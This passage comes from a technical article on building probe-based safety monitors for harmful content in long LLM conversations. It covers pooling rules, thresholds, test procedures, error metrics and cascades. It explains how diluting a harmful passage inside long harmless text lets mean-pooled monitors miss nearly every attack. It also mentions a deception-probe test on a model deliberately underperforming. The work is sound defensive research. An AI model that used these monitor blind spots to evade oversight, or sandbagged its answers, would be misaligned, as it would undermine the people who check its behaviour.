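Most of the improvement comes from the in-house set. It probably contains harder harmless examples than WildChat, and the method is meant to handle these. But outsiders can't easily check a result that depends so much on private data.

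On the biological tests, averaging the top 8 windows accounts for most of the gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score from 65.4% to 78.8%, and the penalty added another 3.3 points. On the chemical-weapons tests, the two changes together added 2.8, 2.8 and 1.7 points on the three models. (The prose gives 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6, which the tables don't support.)

The gains on general high-stakes texts were much smaller, at 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3 points. These texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons conversations. The gains are also uncertain, because a plain average of the six published scores gives 0.6, 1.5 and −0.3. On the same averages, an ordinary attention probe beats the new method by 2.4 to 4.4 points, so a builder working with short texts has little reason to adopt the new method.

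### Training with one rule and scoring with another

Both studies train on averages over 16-token windows but use a moving average in deployment, which requires storing only one number instead of the latest 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the moving average in training, because the window was easy to implement and worked well.

Because of this mismatch, a builder can try many scoring rules without retraining the probe, and the choice of rule can matter. In *Segment-Level Coherence*, results worsened steadily as the weight on the newest score rose from 0.1 to 0.7, for probes trained with either objective.

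Changing the pooling rule after training also changes what a score means. Suppose a probe was trained on averages, and the token scores of a harmless 2,000-token text average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. The sigmoid converts that average to a 12% probability of harm. Taking the maximum instead gives a score of about +4.8, which converts to 99%. The result is no longer a sensible probability, and the old threshold is useless.

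A new threshold can correct a shift that affects all conversations alike, but not behaviour that training never penalised. For example, two harmless four-token texts might have scores of −2, −2, −2, −2 and −4, −4, −4, +4. Both average −2, so training on the mean gives them the same loss, but their maximum scores are −2 and +4.

Matching the rules may take less computation than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store and reload them. Because a linear probe adds little computation, they could train several versions at once on the same activations. A builder who is already running the model over the training data can therefore train one probe for each candidate rule.

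Pooling also affects the direction of the weight vector w that a probe learns. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two ways of extracting a vector from a prompt in four small instruction-tuned models. One took the largest value of each vector component across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. At the same layer, the two harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average, where unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

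Each direction still worked on vectors extracted the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The last-token direction's average AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.940 on the maximum vectors, while the maximum direction's fell only from 0.990 to 0.983 on the last-token vectors.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. Detection from the last token fell by 0.19–0.40 AUROC, but detection from the maximum vectors changed by at most 0.02. This suggests that the two extraction methods use largely separate evidence and that neither direction is the model's only representation of harm. All the prompts were short, single-turn and in English, and the maximum was over raw activations rather than token scores, so the exact angle may not apply to the pooling rules in a long-conversation monitor.

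A large angle isn't enough to predict how much detection will suffer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes kept a similar AUROC on later versions of a model even though the harm direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But detection at a low false-alarm rate can drop sharply even when AUROC falls modestly. When Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to its instruction-tuned version, AUROC fell by 0.057, to 0.922, while detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 18%.

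### What labels for turns and passages would change

If the training data marked the harmful passage, an ordinary per-token loss would work much better. The opening about cleaning products would be labelled harmless in both conversations, so the loss would not push its scores towards 0.5. The harmless turns in a harmful conversation would also become useful negative examples, since they often come from the same user and concern the same subject as the harmful passage. The builder could also check whether the probe's high scores fall inside the passage or on an unrelated word.

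Labelling where the harm occurs in a conversation may take less time than expected. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about six minutes for a 2,000-token conversation, so labelling 1,000 whole conversations takes about 100 hours. If half are harmful and marking the harmful passage in each takes another 30 seconds, that adds about four hours. Judging all 20 turns of each harmful conversation at ten seconds a turn would instead add about 28 hours. Harmless conversations need no extra work, and a builder who inserts harmful requests into synthetic conversations already knows where they are.

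A language model could also supply the labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a larger classifier's probability for each exchange, and it performed about as well as with yes-or-no labels. Running such a classifier after each turn would show the turn at which it first detects harm. For 20 turns of 100 tokens, processing the whole conversation so far each time means processing 21,000 tokens instead of 2,000, though reusing earlier computation avoids most of the extra work. The probe would also learn the classifier's mistakes.

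The harder problem is deciding what the labels should mean. If a user collects an attack plan through 20 ordinary-looking questions, annotators may disagree about which turn is harmful, even if they read each one in context.

A compromise that takes less work is to mark only the turn where the conversation first becomes harmful. Everything before that turn counts as harmless, which solves the problem of the shared opening. Everything from that turn on can form a single positive bag, so annotators don't have to decide whether each later "then" or "thanks" is harmful.

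## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

The builder of a probe must choose a threshold, whatever labels and pooling rule the probe uses. The false-alarm rate measured when setting the threshold holds only for conversations like the ones used to set it, so most of the testing work is collecting the right conversations.

### A test procedure

1. **Fix the false-alarm budget.** It depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the reply, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day might accept 50 false alarms, or 0.05%. If it only sends the conversation to reviewers who can read 500 a day, the budget is 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their separate and exchange classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but both systems refused a smaller share of production traffic. A builder should therefore check the budget in a shadow deployment, where the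 monitor scores real traffic without acting on it.

2. **Collect harmless conversations at every length the service handles.** Each length needs its own large sample. If none of 3,000 harmless conversations raises an alarm, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but 300 such conversations only show that it is probably below 1%. Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 short harmless test prompts and 812 long ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a probe would flag about 33 of the short prompts and perhaps one long prompt.

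3. **Insert harmful passages at controlled shares and positions.** Use the same passages at every length, so that only the harmful share changes, and put them at the start, middle and end of several kinds of filler. A second set that repeats the passage instead of adding filler, as in Chen and colleagues' control, separates dilution from length. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation model, uses more businesslike filler: incident summaries, operational reports and multi-turn threads of up to 32,000 tokens. The inserted requests must not appear in the training data. Kramár and colleagues had to discard 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched their short training data.

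4. **Add hard negatives and harm spread across turns.** Kramár and colleagues' hard negatives include questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. For spread-out harm, a builder can use escalating conversations and also scatter pieces of one harmful text through a document, as *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* does. Each harmful format needs a harmless counterpart, such as a security conversation that never becomes malicious.

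5. **Compare pooling rules on the same probe weights.** Score every token once, save the scores and apply each rule to them, with a separate threshold for each rule at the same budget. At four bytes per score, a 900,000-token prompt takes up 3.6 megabytes, compared with gigabytes for its activations. Any difference then comes from the pooling rule. Afterwards, train a probe for each promising rule to see whether the order changes.

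6. **Report misses and false alarms for each length.** If 5% of attacks were long, the averaging probe in the Gemini experiment would have an overall miss rate of 18%, which gives no hint that it misses nearly every long attack. A report should also state the greatest length tested. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of probes and classifiers, for example, cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

### A threshold set on short texts

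Suppose a builder sets a threshold on harmless 400-token texts with a budget of 1%, then applies it to 20,000-token texts. As before, harmless conversations average −2 with a spread of 0.5 between conversations, and single tokens vary around their conversation's average with a standard deviation of 2. The harmful texts contain 100 tokens that average +6, with the same standard deviation.

| | Mean of all tokens | Highest token |
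|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 400-token texts | −0.84 | 6.4 |
| False alarms and misses at 400 tokens | 1% and 5% | 1% and 0% |
| Same threshold at 20,000 tokens | 1% and 99% | 32% and 0% |
| Threshold from 20,000-token texts | −0.84 | 8.1 |
| False alarms and misses with that threshold | 1% and 99% | 1% and 0% |

The same mistake causes opposite errors depending on the pooling method. With the mean, the harmful texts' scores fall towards −2 and the monitor misses nearly all of these texts. With the maximum, the monitor still catches them but also flags a third of the harmless texts.

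A separate threshold for long texts repairs the maximum in this example. It does nothing for the mean, because the harmless averages are as spread out at 20,000 tokens as at 400, which leaves the threshold where it was. (Suspicious-looking words in real harmless text would make the maximum do worse than this.)

Setting a separate threshold for each text length can help the mean detect harmful texts when the harmless texts of a given length are similar. Suppose a service's 2,000-token texts are all meeting transcripts, whose average scores center on −2 with a spread of only 0.1. Transcripts with the harmful passage average −1.6, so the old threshold of −0.84 misses all of them. A threshold set on harmless transcripts would be about −1.75 and miss only 9%.

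Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report such a case in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Diluted harmful prompts averaged −3.8, which was below the original threshold but above the harmless prompts' average of −23.7. Resetting the threshold to about −18, for a false-alarm rate of 1%, caught every diluted prompt tested. However, the added harmless sentences themselves scored above −18, so the new threshold might also flag long harmless texts made of similar sentences.

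Setting a different threshold for each conversation length works only if the scores of harmless and harmful conversations separate at every length. A plot of both groups' scores against length shows whether they do.

Using different thresholds for different conversation lengths causes two problems. First, if conversations are grouped by length, a few extra tokens can move one into the next group and change the verdict, so a threshold that changes smoothly with length is preferable. Second, a live monitor checks a conversation repeatedly as it grows. If its false-alarm rate is 1% at each of ten lengths, a conversation that reaches all ten could have up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. To measure the actual rate, the builder has to replay complete harmless conversations and count those that trigger an alarm at any point.

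A streaming test should also record how many harmful tokens came before the alarm, because an alarm can come after most of the harmful answer has reached the user. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags the exchange at any point during the reply, and they note that this may understate the attackers' success.

### Fixing the pooling rule in advance

A September 2026 experiment on deception probes showed how much a result can depend on which tokens are averaged. Two probes trained on role-playing dialogues scored 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some from a model that was deliberately underperforming. One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and the other over its last four tokens. Both also scored versions of the answers that gave the same choice in one fixed sentence.

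| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Rewriting the answers raised AUROC by 0.207 with whole-response averaging but lowered it by 0.192 when only the last four tokens were used. Someone who tried only one of these rules might therefore conclude that the original wording was hurting the probe, or that it was helping, depending on the rule. The choice of rule also changes the result on the original answers, from a probe that ranks most deceptive answers below honest ones to a probe slightly better than chance.

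Each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule less well than one using shared weights. The final test also covered only one small Llama model. But the experimenter chose the four-token window using other models' results and fixed the analysis before the final test, so the reversal didn't come from trying many windows and reporting the most striking one.

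A builder should likewise choose the pooling rule, the window length and the tokens to include before looking at the test data. Suppose eight rules each catch half of all attacks. On a test set of 100 attacks, each rule's measured detection rate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the rule that scored best would look about 7 points better than it is. Rules that score the same texts make related errors, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but choosing on the test data would still favour whichever rule was lucky.

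Setting the threshold and testing the monitor requires three separate sets of conversations: one to train the probe, one to choose the rule and threshold, and one for a single final test. The sets shouldn't share inserted passages or filler documents. Published work doesn't always keep the sets separate. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a separate classifier, they chose the weights that worked best on the test set. This probably did little harm, because equal weights did almost as well for their best pair.

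### The choice of metric can decide the winner

A builder who wants one number for comparing probes has to decide how much each kind of error matters. If a share π of conversations is harmful, the expected cost per conversation is

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + π × miss rate × cost of a miss

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate should then get about 10 times the weight of the miss rate. Kramár and colleagues' weights happen to have the same ratio, with 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses.

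Their published totals for the averaging probe and the running average come out if one first averages the error rates within each of three groups:

| Probe | Ordinary traffic flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% |
| Linear, running average | 7.3% | 46.1% | 7.1% |
| Selected windowed probe | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% |

With w for the weight on misses, the overall error is

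(50 × ordinary + 2 × hard negatives + w × misses)/(52 + w)

Changing only w, and leaving each probe's threshold where it was, gives these totals:

| Weight on misses | Mean | Running average | Windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 (the study's choice) | 6.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 29.4% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

The running average beats the mean when the weight on misses is above about 7.7. At a weight of 50, where a percentage point of misses counts as much as a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic, the running average also beats the windowed probe, despite raising many false alarms on hard negatives. The windowed probe beats the mean at all four weights, so that result depends much less on the choice of weight.

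The ranking also depends on how the error rates are averaged. Weighting each of the nine error rates separately, as in the earlier recalculation, counts misses five times instead of once and puts the running average ahead of the mean even at the study's own weights. The table shows only how the ranking changes with the metric. It doesn't show how well each probe could do under a given metric, because a builder who changed the weights would also choose new thresholds.

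Comparing miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids the need for weights. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false-alarm rates but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in a probe could push it over a limit. Plotting the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates, for instance 0.05% to 5%, reduces this problem and shows how the miss rate would change if the limit changed later.

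### Cascades

Maximum and windowed rules catch short harmful passages but can raise too many false alarms for a monitor that blocks users directly. They are practical in a cascade, where a false alarm by the probe only sends the conversation to a classifier that uses more compute, instead of interrupting the user.

In a month-long shadow deployment of Anthropic's production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe therefore escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the system flagged. The final score gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier's a weight of 0.45, because the two tend to make different errors.

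Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes conversations that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 8% of cases went to Flash, though an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. The two models together had a lower error than the selected probe or Flash alone, but the error bars overlap.

The published error rates on long prompts show how much a sensitive pooling rule can gain from this. Suppose the running average sends everything above its threshold to Flash, and Flash alone decides:

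| First stage | Harmless long prompts sent to Flash | Long attacks missed by the cascade | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Running average | 13.55% | 6.06% to 7.79% | at most 0.7% |
| Mean | 0.5% | at least 99.13% | at most 0.5% |

The ranges depend on whether the two stages miss the same attacks. With the running average in front, Flash processes only about one in seven harmless long prompts, and the cascade's miss rate is at most 1.73 percentage points higher than that of Flash alone. The saving would be much smaller for a service where people mostly discuss security, because the running average would send about three-quarters of those conversations to Flash.

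A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses, as the last row shows. Replacing Flash with a perfect classifier wouldn't catch any more attacks in that row. Loosening the threshold on the mean helps somewhat, but dilution still keeps attacks from scoring reliably above harmless conversations. In the 20-turn example, raising the mean's allowed false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 5.5% raises detection from under 1% to only 21%.

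It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold to limit misses, then check whether the service can handle the escalations. Cunningham and colleagues did this for an earlier cascade whose first stage was a small language model. They chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

McKenzie and colleagues instead escalate the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median and average the two monitors' scores. With this rule, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B needed to read only 40% of the conversations to perform as well as when it read all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the median conversation is a typical harmless one, so this rule would escalate typical harmless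 conversations rather than borderline ones.

A builder should also send a random sample of unescalated conversations to the second stage, because it can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the inserted test passages. Those passages remain the main check, since a random sample would contain too few missed cases to estimate the miss rate well. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the probe misses half of the harmful ones, a sample of 100,000 would contain about five missed cases.

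### Choosing a rule to try first

The table gives a starting point for each situation. When two situations apply at once, such as a short passage in a live conversation, the monitor should pass both tests.

| Situation | First choice | Main risk | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful passage in a long text | Highest average over a window of 10 to 40 tokens | More false alarms as texts get longer | Harmless texts and hard negatives at the greatest length served |
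| Evidence spread throughout the text | Mean, or attention if the training texts resemble the traffic | One harmful turn disappears among harmless ones | A single harmful turn inserted into conversations of increasing length |
| Very long turns | Overlapping windows within each turn | Harm that depends on two distant parts of the turn | The same request whole and in two pieces, at several distances |
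| Live streaming | Highest value of a slow moving average, with a weight of about 0.1 on the newest score | False alarms from repeated checks, and alarms that come too late | Complete conversations replayed token by token, with the time of each alarm |
| Tight false-alarm budget | A windowed probe as the first stage of a cascade | The second stage never sees the probe's misses | The probe's own miss rate at its escalation threshold, for each length |
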